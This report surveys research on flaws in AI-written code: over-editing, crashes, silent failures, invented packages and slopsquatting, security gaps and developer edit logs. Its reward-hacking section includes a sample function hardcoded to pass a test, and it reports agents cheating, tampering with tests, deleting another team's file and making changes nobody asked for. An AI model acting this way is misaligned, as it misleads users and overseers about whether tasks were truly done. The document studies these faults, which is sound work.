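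Writing the code took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. The report took another 90 seconds and $0.17, and the test another 15 seconds and $0.06 in the background. In a trial on 40 small tasks, the share of reported decisions described with the gap in the request, the agent's choice and a possible alternative rose from 3% to 46%. A language model did the scoring, and the trial did not measure whether the reports helped users find mistakes.

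A report on a one-line edit is hard to justify if it takes longer than the edit. A single sentence such as "I put the names in alphabetical order" would be enough for the organiser to object, even without knowing Python.

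## Experiments on changes nobody asked for

When an assistant guesses at the meaning of a vague request, the guess at least concerns something the user asked for. Assistants also change things the request never mentioned. Suppose the organiser types "remove the duplicates but keep the sign-up order" and gets this:

```diff
 def waiting_list(names):
-    return names
+    names = [n for n in names if n.isalpha()]
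+    return list(dict.fromkeys(names))
```

The last line does what the organiser asked. The line above it keeps only names made entirely of letters, so O'Brien and Anne-Marie disappear from the waiting list. The test still passes because its names, Ann and Bob, contain only letters.

Over-editing means changing more code than the request needs. It slows down review, because the reviewer has to check every changed line, and it can break behaviour that no test covers. A user who can't read the diff may not notice until someone complains.

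*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a real case of adding one option to a function that writes tables as text. An agent working alone wrote a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. In a second setup, a reviewing model asked what would happen if someone also wanted to read such tables. The agent then added a function for reading them and removed an existing variable, and this 32-line change failed.

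### Measuring the excess

Measuring over-editing requires knowing how small a correct edit could have been. For this reason, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, added the bugs themselves. They took 400 correct Python functions, averaging about ten lines, and put one or two small mistakes in each, such as `<` in place of `<=`. They kept a function only if the mistake made its tests fail. Fixing the mistakes took a single-token change in half of the functions and never touched more than two lines.

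Let C be the faulty function, G the known small repair and M the model's version. The distance between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version:

d(X, Y) = token changes between X and Y / tokens in the longer of the two

The excess edit distance is how much further the model moved from the faulty code than it needed to:

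E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

In a 40-token function where one token should change, the known repair has a distance of 1/40 = 0.025. If the model replaces eleven tokens, its repair has a distance of 11/40 = 0.275, and the excess is 0.275 − 0.025 = 0.25. If it replaces one token and adds ten, the function grows to 50 tokens, and the excess is 11/50 − 1/40 = 0.195, which is also the average excess across all the models tested. The averages include only repairs that passed the tests.

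The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. In the pairs where a majority had a preference, the developers found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review 95% of the time and more faithful to the original 97% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also measured added complexity, a score that rises with extra branches and nesting, but it agreed with the developers only about 70% of the time.

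Size is still only a stand-in for effort. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) points out that longer, explicit code may be easier to understand than short, complicated code.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One of the 400 functions had an off-by-one error, and changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. This version also passed all five tests, so a benchmark that reports only pass@1 would score the two repairs equally.

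Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the typical number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Newer models did not always insert fewer lines than the ones they replaced.

Across all the functions, models that passed many tests could still change much more code than necessary. GPT-5.5 solved 82% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.30, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91% with an average excess of 0.07.

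To find out what the extra changes were, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Many repairs fell into several categories:

| Kind of change | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added checks, validation or fallbacks | 64% |
| Solved the whole task again in a different way | 63% |
| Changed the output or other effects of the function | 35% |
| Added features, such as extra plots | 24% |
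| Added backup data or resources | 3% |

Unrequested changes to the output are the most dangerous kind for a user who relies on the tests. One function recorded processor usage and wrote each measurement on its own line of a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also made the function save all the measurements as a single list. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line could have stopped working.

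### Asking the model to keep the original code

The basic request in the experiment ended with "Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues tested a second condition, which differed only in adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by 26.6%, and pass@1 rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 settings, which included many models both with and without extended reasoning, and pass@1 rose in 40 of them. These are some of the models with reasoning:

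| Model | Excess, basic request | Excess, with instruction | pass@1, basic request | pass@1, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91% | 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72% | 81% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the restriction helps because it leads models to treat the existing code as evidence of what the user wants. A simpler explanation is that models that change fewer lines have fewer chances to break something.

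The exact wording of the prompt matters less than the idea. Asking the small model Qwen3-14B to limit its repair to three lines cut the excess from 0.12 to 0.02 and left pass@1 almost unchanged. Asking it to locate the bug before fixing it cut the excess to 0.05 and gave the highest pass@1 of the five wordings tested.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found a similar effect by removing the instruction to make minimal edits from its standard prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision, which is roughly the share of edited lines that were needed, fell by 40 percentage points. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5's precision was only 61% on a harder set of bugs, though it passed the tests on 84% of tasks.

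The instruction also fails for some models. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested a long, strict version on Olmo3 7B, a small model that edited heavily, by having it edit Rust functions written by five different models. The strict prompt made Olmo3's edits slightly smaller on code from three of those models and larger on code from the other two.

Most of the models tested made more unrequested changes when another model had written the code. In one example, Olmo3 renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`, which had nothing to do with the request. The difference was modest, at most 14%, but someone who switches between assistants might see more of these changes.

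### Whether extra safeguards are welcome

A developer who asks for a bug fix may also welcome input checks, in which case the unrequested changes are as much a sign of helpfulness as of carelessness.

Zhu and colleagues tested part of this objection with a blinded audit. One person read 100 working repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits (82% of the clear cases), 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The measure therefore mostly detects real over-editing, but it also flags some valid alternative fixes.

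The audit measured whether the edits were necessary, but a developer may welcome an unnecessary check. The basic request may also have invited additions, since it included an instruction to "complete" the function as well as fix it. The functions were short, and their planted bugs were simpler than most faults in real projects. The experiment did not cover requests for new features or reorganised code, where the user may want large changes.

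A smaller edit can also be worse, because it may pass the current tests and still leave part of the job undone. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a program that had to be adapted to a newer version of Python, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, while an agent changed only the few places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests, but code added to the project later relied on the developer's definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed with the agent's version. The comparison favours the developer, because the later code came from people who already had that definition.

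The safeguard in the waiting list has a drawback that its author may not foresee, because it relies on a guess about what a valid name looks like. An assistant can avoid this by making only the requested change and offering the check separately, so that the organiser could point out that some names contain apostrophes.

### Agents in whole projects

Agents also write larger changes than developers do. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 systems that repair real projects. The typical system's successful changes were 122% larger than the developers' own. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small changes did no better than those whose prompts didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than Zhu's experiment because the systems also differed in many other ways.

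Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined the extra lines in 6,728 successful changes that 18 recent models had made with GitHub's Copilot agent on SWE-bench Verified. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may want.

The team then undid each block of changed code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. But the tests do not cover everything that matters. When the team also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix, developers had the smaller share of unneeded blocks. This second check favours developers, since it uses their own work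 as the standard.

Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the team examined further, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by suppressing an error, so a reviewer can't skip them as harmless. Almost none were leftovers from debugging. The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix, so stopping an agent as soon as its own tests pass removes very little of it.

Removing unneeded code afterwards works only partly. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their change and drop whatever they could not justify. About two thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, but this was only 36% of all the unneeded code. Automatically removing every block that the available tests did not require removed 67% of the unneeded code, but it also removed a lot of needed code, and 11% of the changes no longer solved the task.

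Agents may also edit when there is nothing to do. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents reports of 200 bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents changed the working code in 35–65% of cases. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug first, and to make no edit if the bug was gone, raised the share of cases where it correctly left the code alone from 65% to 81%. But when an earlier fix was incomplete, the same instruction lowered the share of cases where it edited the code from 29% to 19%.

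An outdated instruction file can cause much larger changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the file that told agents how to write code no longer matched the project. OpenAI's Codex rewrote existing code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that favoured following the existing code stopped the rewrites. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

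### Training models to make small edits

In Zhu's experiment, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5 added more complexity with reasoning than without. Larger models did not consistently produce a smaller excess. Within one family, it rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

Training can change the habit more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters by having it write 16 repairs for each faulty program and scoring them:

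- A repair that passes the tests scores 0.1 − E, where E is its excess edit distance.
- A repair that fails scores −0.2.

The one-token repair in the earlier example scores 0.1. The version that replaces eleven tokens scores 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, only slightly higher than a failure. If the excess is above 0.3, a working repair scores lower than a broken one.

The model solved 78% of tasks involving kinds of bugs that were not in its training, with an excess of only 0.05, and its general coding ability did not decline. Rewarding only correct answers gave an excess of 0.19. Training the model to imitate the smallest repairs taught it particular corrections rather than a general preference for small edits. It solved 93% of tasks with familiar bugs but only 46% of those with unfamiliar ones.

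The way companies commonly train coding models may contribute to over-editing. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) found that edits grew as training on correctness alone continued. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) compared training on correctness alone with training that also rewards precise edits. They tested the models on faulty programs and separately asked them to fix programs that were already correct. The table shows their results for a 9-billion-parameter model and for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

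| Model | Tests passed | Lines edited (average) | Edited lines that were needed | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 13.7 | 44% | 37% |
| Trained on tests only | 64% | 11.9 | 42% | 31% |
| Trained on tests and precision | 63% | 3.0 | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 4.1 | 62% | 48% |

Training on tests alone made this model more likely to "repair" correct code, though it did not make its edits larger. Adding the reward for precision cut the edits to about three lines, with almost no drop in passed tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a current model, solved far more tasks than the small model trained for precision, but its edits were less precise.

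Too strong a preference for small edits causes the opposite fault, in which the model leaves out changes the user asked for. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 to make edits half as large, which improved its success rate on most of the code. But the trained model returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged, and when renaming something, it often failed to replace the old name everywhere.

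## What is wrong with faulty generated code

Most of the experiments so far scored whole answers as right or wrong. Other researchers collect faulty programs and sort them by what went wrong, but their categories are hard to compare. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that many schemes fit only one study, benchmark or programming language, so similar faults get different names. How a fault shows up matters most to the user of an assistant. The fault may stop the program, appear only with certain inputs, or give no sign at all.

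Such collections show which faults models produce, but not how often users encounter them, because researchers choose the tasks and usually test the code exactly as the model wrote it. An editor would underline some of these faults in red before anyone ran the program, and an agent might repair others without mentioning them.

### Code that stops the program

Suppose the organiser asks for a function that saves the waiting list, and the assistant writes this:

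```python
def save_list(names):
    with open("waiting_list.json", "w") as file:
        json.dump(names, file)
```

The function needs Python's `json` module, but the file lacks the line `import json`. The program starts normally and stops with the message "name 'json' is not defined" only when someone saves the list. By then, `open` has emptied the file that held the previously saved list. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, would have prevented the program from starting.

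In languages such as C++ and Java, a compiler translates the program before it runs and rejects it if a name is missing. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) used a language model to classify 86,726 generated programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had failed to compile or crashed. Seven models, mostly small ones from 2024 and early 2025, had written these programs for 1,651 competition-style problems. The classifications exactly matched those of human experts on 81–91% of a sample, depending on the language and type of error.

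Missing imports made up 57% of the compiler errors in C++ but only 8% in Java, which loads its most basic functions automatically. Type mismatches were the most common error in Java and Rust, at 43%. An example is combining an ordinary integer with Java's special type for very large integers.

Imports come at the top of a file, so a model writing from top to bottom must choose them before writing the code that needs them. This probably explains some of the missing imports. When the models reasoned before answering, missing imports fell from 57% to 41% of the C++ errors. Nogueira and colleagues also suspect that the models' training data included contest solutions that omit imports.

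Newer models seem to leave out imports much less often. In C++, GPT-oss 120B, the most recent of the seven models, did so once, compared with 198 times for GPT-4.1-mini and 1,331 times for the weakest model.

An error message makes a missing import easy to repair, but the rest of the program may still be wrong. When the older models received the message and tried again, they fixed 80% of the missing imports, but only 12% of these cases ended with a program that passed all the tests. When they retried after a crash, 20–34% of cases, depending on the type of crash, ended with a program that ran but gave wrong output, and only 4–10% with one that passed. A stronger model would repair more, but an agent that stops as soon as the error message disappears still risks accepting a program that silently gives wrong output.

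### Code that fails on certain inputs

This function returns the next person on the waiting list:

```python
def next_person(names):
    return names[0]
```

Generated code can work until it is given an empty list, then stop with the error "list index out of range". Reading beyond the ends of a list was the most common crash in C, C++ and Java, accounting for 46–60% of crashes. Its share across all four languages rose from 36% on the easiest problems to 48% on the hardest.

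People rarely mention empty lists in short requests, and the most common code for the job assumes the list has at least one item. A model that doesn't run its code also has to work out each variable's values from the text alone.

Whether the user notices the mistake can depend on the programming language. In one of the Java examples, a program tries to read item `i - 2` of a list when `i` is 1. Java lists have no item −1, so the program stops with an error. In Python, item −1 is the last item, so the same mistake would give a wrong value without an error message.

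Java hides a different mistake:

```java
int a = 100000;
int b = a * a;   // 1410065408 instead of 10000000000
```

A Java `int` cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647, so a larger result wraps round to a meaningless value. Rust can check for this at run time and stop the program. Numbers that were too large caused 44% of the crashes in Rust but only 4–5% in the other three languages. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the same mistake often goes unnoticed in other languages. Python avoids it because its whole numbers have no fixed maximum.

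They excluded programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because judging those requires knowing what the program was meant to do. Other studies classify wrong logic, mostly in code from older models. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find bugs in generated Java. Mistakes in control flow, which determines which steps run and when, made up 48% of the bugs in GPT-4o's code but 21% in code from OpenCoder-8B, a small open model. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that failure to handle corner cases, such as an empty list, was the second most common type of bug in code from PanGu-Coder, an early model. The mix varies so much between models that no single ranking of logical mistakes applies to all of them.

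### Silent failures

In a January 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs argued that newer models increasingly produce code that runs but is wrong. He gave nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude Python code that used a column missing from its table. No edit could supply the missing data, so the right response was to point out the problem. According to AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), GPT-4 gave a useful answer ten times out of ten and GPT-4.1 nine times, while GPT-5 wrote plausible but incorrect code every time. The older models tended to report the missing column or add a check for it, according to the summary of Twiss's article in *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026).

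The organiser could run into the same problem by asking for everyone who has not paid, when the file contains no record of payments. Here are two possible answers:

```python
unpaid = [p for p in people if not p["paid"]]
unpaid = [p for p in people if not p.get("paid", False)]
```

The first line stops with an error that names `paid`, so the organiser learns that the information is missing. The second treats a missing entry as "not paid" and returns everyone, including those who paid in cash. Programmers often write the second form to prevent crashes. Such fallbacks are among the additions that Zhu and colleagues often found in over-edited repairs.

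Twiss suspects that companies train models on whether users accept the code, and that inexperienced users accept anything that runs. A blog reply, *Are AI Code Assistants Getting Better or Worse* (2026), agrees that the training checks only whether the user is happy, but adds no evidence. Training on test results could have a similar effect, since a program that stops with an error normally fails its tests, even if the error message is helpful.

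The experiment used only one task, which is too few to show a general decline, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. The experiment does show that a model with better benchmark scores can be worse at reporting that a request is impossible. Most benchmarks don't measure this because all their tasks have solutions.

### Invented packages

A package is ready-made code that its author has published for others to use. Python programmers usually download packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Assistants sometimes suggest packages that do not exist:

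```text
pip install made-up-name
```

If nobody has registered the name, the command fails harmlessly. But anyone with an email address can publish on these registries. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone asks models many programming questions, collects the names they invent and registers harmful packages under those names. The command then puts the attacker's code on the user's computer.

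In a study presented at USENIX Security 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Across all models, the figure was 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names, according to *PackMonitor* (2026).

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

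| Model | Invented, of packages named for Python | Invented, of packages named for JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Across both languages, the rates were 3.6–5.0% of packages named. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rate similar to those of the commercial models, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among leading models. But the best rate is no better than in the older study, where GPT-4 Turbo also had a rate of 3.6%. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

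Invented names are hard to count because a correct import can use a different name from the package that provides it. For example, `import yaml` is correct Python, but the package is called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, mostly because they included such names. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the rates too low.

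Models probably invent these names by following the usual patterns for naming packages, or by repeating informal names from tutorials. Because companies train their models on much of the same text, different models make some of the same mistakes. All five models invented 104 of the same names, and 54 of those differ from a real package's name by one character. An attacker who registers one of the shared names could reach users of several assistants at once.

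So far, few people seem to have tried. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) appeared in the registries within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people trying to block attacks. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the study could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

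Smaller models name nonexistent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Retrieving relevant information before the model answered reduced this to 11.5%. An agent can also look a package up before installing it, but a package that is in the registry may still be unsafe.

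In these tests, the models came up with the names themselves. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes this from induced hallucination, where the user asks for a package that doesn't exist. One such request in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) mentioned a deadline and named a nonexistent npm package for loading settings from a file. Of 17 models, 16 responded as if the package existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, examples, a list of options and even a security tip. In another case, a model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives the reader a reason not to check. A user who half-remembers a name could easily make such a request. As in Twiss's test, the models accept a false assumption and build on it.

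### Outdated library calls

A model's training data includes many years of code, so it often contains more examples of an old way of doing something than of the current one. The result can be a call to a function that has since disappeared, which stops the program, or to one that still works but that its makers advise against. This line, meant to record when someone signed up, is of the second kind:

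```python
signed_up = datetime.utcnow().timestamp()
```

`utcnow` returns the time in UTC, the international reference time, but does not label it as UTC. `timestamp` then treats the time as local. On a computer in Berlin in winter, the result is an hour too early. Python 3.12 deprecated `utcnow` in favor of `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, which includes the label. The old line may produce a warning, but the program continues.

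If some sign-ups go through the old line of code and others through a correct one, the waiting list can end up in the wrong order. A test on a server set to UTC would not detect this, because the two versions give the same result there.

Error counts measure only part of the problem. In Nogueira's collection, 3–5% of the compiler errors came from using a field or function that the code does not have. That figure includes both outdated and invented names, but excludes outdated calls that still run. The contest problems also required few outside packages, where most changes that make calls outdated happen. The assistant can avoid many of these mistakes if the context includes the current documentation or the version numbers the project uses.

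### Security flaws

Suppose the organiser's program writes each sign-up to a log:

```python
log.write(f"[{time}] Signed up: {name}\n")
```

An attacker can submit a name that contains a line break followed by `[09:15] Signed up: Zoe`. The log then shows a second sign-up that never took place. This flaw is called log injection. Replacing line breaks in the name before logging it prevents the attack. Ordinary tests would not reveal the flaw, because they use names without line breaks, such as Ann and Bob.

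Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured how often models write code that works but has flaws of this kind. They used 119 short tasks in five programming languages, none of which mentioned security. Each of 32 models produced 100 programs per task. One set of tests checked whether a program did its job, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. The main measure is

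gap = share of programs that work − share that work and resist the attack

Among the newest large models from seven companies, the gap ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Newer models write safer code, but the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure can understate the improvement. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap only fell from about 31% to 28%, while the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The proportion of working programs with a flaw, which is the gap divided by the share that worked, fell from about 44% to 30%. OpenAI's models improved more, from a gap of about 30% for GPT-4o to 10% for GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.

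Progress also differs between types of flaw. Log injection remained in nearly all the working programs from every company's models, while flaws that let an attacker trick a server into contacting the wrong address became rarer throughout. Some newer models also introduced new flaws. For one search task, older models wrote a plain text search, but the newest ones from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This allows more flexible searches, but an attacker could also use it to block the site with a pattern such as `(a+)+$`, which can keep a program busy for hours when applied to a long row of a's followed by another letter.

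A library's design can prevent a flaw whatever code the model writes. A program that receives a digitally signed message should accept only the expected signing method. For this task, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, but only 4% of the working Python programs were, because the Python library requires the programmer to specify the method. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend including secure functions in the model's context.

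Asking for secure code does not reliably produce it. In *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of leading models' programs were vulnerable when the prompt asked for security and included the checking tool's rules. Results on larger programs are worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs in BaxBench, which asks for complete server applications. In SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request contained hints about the danger.

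All these benchmarks use tasks where a security mistake is possible, so a gap of 13% doesn't mean that 13% of everyday edits are unsafe. Some everyday edits, such as centring a notice, give an attacker nothing to exploit. The benchmarks can also miss flaws, because a program that resists one prepared attack may still be open to others.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

Some code is wrong because the model aimed at the test instead of the task:

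```python
def waiting_list(names):
    if names == ["Ann", "Bob", "Ann"]:
        return ["Ann", "Bob"]
    return names
```

This code passes the test from the first example but removes no other duplicates. Such behaviour is known as reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Training on test results can encourage it, because a wrong answer that passes the test earns the same reward as a correct one. An agent may also change the test itself.

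The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

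The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but the rates are not specific to code. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The instructions matter too. In Vaid's (2026) experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do.

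Users' complaints can't supply the missing everyday rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. Only 6.0% concern reward hacking and 1.2% tampering with tests, compared with 17.2% for destructive actions such as deleting files. Users notice missing files, but they have no reason to report an agent that cheats successfully, because all they see is a passing test.

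## Logs of developers using assistants at work

Editors can record whether a developer accepts an assistant's code, changes it, deletes it or asks again. These logs come from real work, which benchmarks and experiments can only imitate. But they don't record what the developer wanted, so researchers have to infer from behaviour whether an edit was good.

### After an edit at Google

Nam and colleagues studied four weeks of logs from early 2025 for Transform Code, a feature in Google's internal editor that edits code according to a developer's instructions. They included only developers who had used it at least 24 times that month, the median for all users, to exclude people who were just trying it out with requests such as "hi". For each edit, they looked at what the developer did next in the same part of the code within ten minutes.

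| Next action | After rejecting the edit | After accepting the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Deleted something | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Sent another request | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Pasted | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cut | 3.1% | 5.1% |

After a rejection, developers were more likely to start typing than to ask again. Of those who asked again, 22.2% then made another request.

After an acceptance, about 62% of developers' next actions were typing or deleting. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that 60% of code generated from requests needs manual changes. The figures don't support that, because they cover only cases in which the developer did something else in the same place, and so leave out every edit that was accepted and then left alone. Some of the typing may also have been new work rather than corrections.

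### Asking again in the same words

Developers who asked again often changed nothing in the request. Nam and colleagues give two figures for this, 7% and 20%, because they counted it in two ways:

- Of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous request word for word, within ten minutes and within three lines of the same place.
- Of about 108,000 pairs of requests made within ten minutes on similar code, about 22,000 (20%) were identical.

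The first figure is a share of all requests, and the second of quick follow-ups only. For example, if 35 of 100 requests were quick follow-ups and 7 of those were identical, the rate would be 7% by the first count and 20% by the second. The two counts must come from different samples, since 100,000 requests can't contain 108,000 consecutive pairs. The paper does not explain how the samples are related.

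One developer sent the same request up to 13 times. Developers who reworded a request usually changed very little. The researchers read about 130 pairs of requests and found that around half were two separate tasks, such as "rename this" followed by "add null check". In the rest, the second request was usually a light edit of the first.

Developers seem to weigh the effort of writing a better request against the benefit they expect from it. Repeating a request takes almost no effort and sometimes brings a better answer, but it doesn't help when semantic collapse produces the same mistake again.

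### What 72 failed requests left out

To find out what was missing from failed requests, the researchers first needed to know what the developers had wanted. In 52 cases, an unhappy developer had submitted the correct edit as feedback. Another 107 cases came from requests that developers had repeated word for word. For these, the researchers took the code as it stood 30 minutes later and checked by hand that it matched the request. They set some cases aside for a later test and dropped those that asked only for documentation or simple renaming, leaving 72.

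A language model compared each request with the intended edit and explained what the request lacked. Three researchers then sorted the gaps into five kinds, with up to two kinds per request.

| What was missing | Requests | Example | What the model needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific details, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector" | The type of the vector |
| How to make the change | 28 | "replace with read -r-p" | That the script should put the user's input directly into the variables |
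| Where to make the change, or how much to change | 6 | "surround values with #" | That this applied to every function call in the selected lines |
| Facts about the rest of the project | 11 | "add", followed by the name of a library | The library's location, and that it belonged in a particular build rule |
| The goal | 12 | "make it simpler" | That the code should keep its original behaviour |

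Five requests seemed clear enough as they were. The other 67 had 85 gaps in total, so at least 18 lacked two kinds of information.

An agent might fill some of these gaps by searching the project, but it would struggle much more with "make it simpler" if nothing in the project showed which behaviour mattered.

The counts show only roughly why requests fail. The team left out long edits to keep manual checking practical, and most of the original cases came from developers who repeated a request without rewording it.

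### Repairing a request with and without the answer

For 43 of the 72 requests (60%), Transform Code produced an edit equivalent to the wanted one after a language model with access to that edit reworded the request. Some of the other edits could not be described in a short request, such as one that needed dozens of imports with no clear pattern. In other cases, the model was not capable of the edit, or its version was better than the developer's.

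The rewriting model had an advantage in this test because it was given the answer. The team also built AutoPrompter, which receives only the request, the code and the failed edit. It uses the five kinds of missing information as a checklist and writes several versions of the request, each filling a different gap. For the request "simplify this", it wrote "Replace the loop with a more concise list comprehension for better readability", referring to a compact way to build a list in Python. Given the rewritten request, Transform Code shortened the loop without changing what it did.

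AutoPrompter then has to choose among its versions. It did best when it chose the one whose edit differed most from the failed edit. This method repaired 9 of 33 requests in a separate test set (27%), while choosing the version it rated most promising repaired 17%. Even rewriting with access to the wanted edit repaired only 37% of this set, so AutoPrompter achieved about three quarters of what was possible.

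With only 33 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 45%. All 33 requests had already failed, so the test could not measure how often a rewrite would spoil a request that would have worked. The researchers also didn't compare AutoPrompter with rerunning the original requests, which might have fixed a few by chance.

### Keeping or deleting accepted code

Liang and colleagues followed 5,831 pieces of generated code after 1,141 developers had accepted them in a VS Code extension. The extension saved the file whenever a developer paused for a second. The dataset, DECODE, contains 53,614 before-and-after pairs in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Developers had described what they wanted in a comment for only 697 of the 5,831 pieces (12%), so the dataset is mainly evidence about autocomplete.

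Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. When the first edit was instead a small adjustment, such as renaming a variable, the next edit removed the completion in 23% of cases.

Most of the remaining code changed little. In 36% of cases, code added by the developer made up less than 5% of the final version. When developers did make changes, they usually changed what the code did:

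| Purpose of the edit | Share of saved edits |
|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% |
| Fixing syntax, formatting or comments | 14% |
| Adjusting names or values | 10% |
| Removing the completion | 9% |

The data probably exaggerate how often developers keep or delete code rather than rewrite it. To be sure they were tracking the same completion, the researchers kept only complete deletions and versions that closely resembled the original, which would have excluded many heavily rewritten versions. The completions also came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and developers might keep more code from current models.

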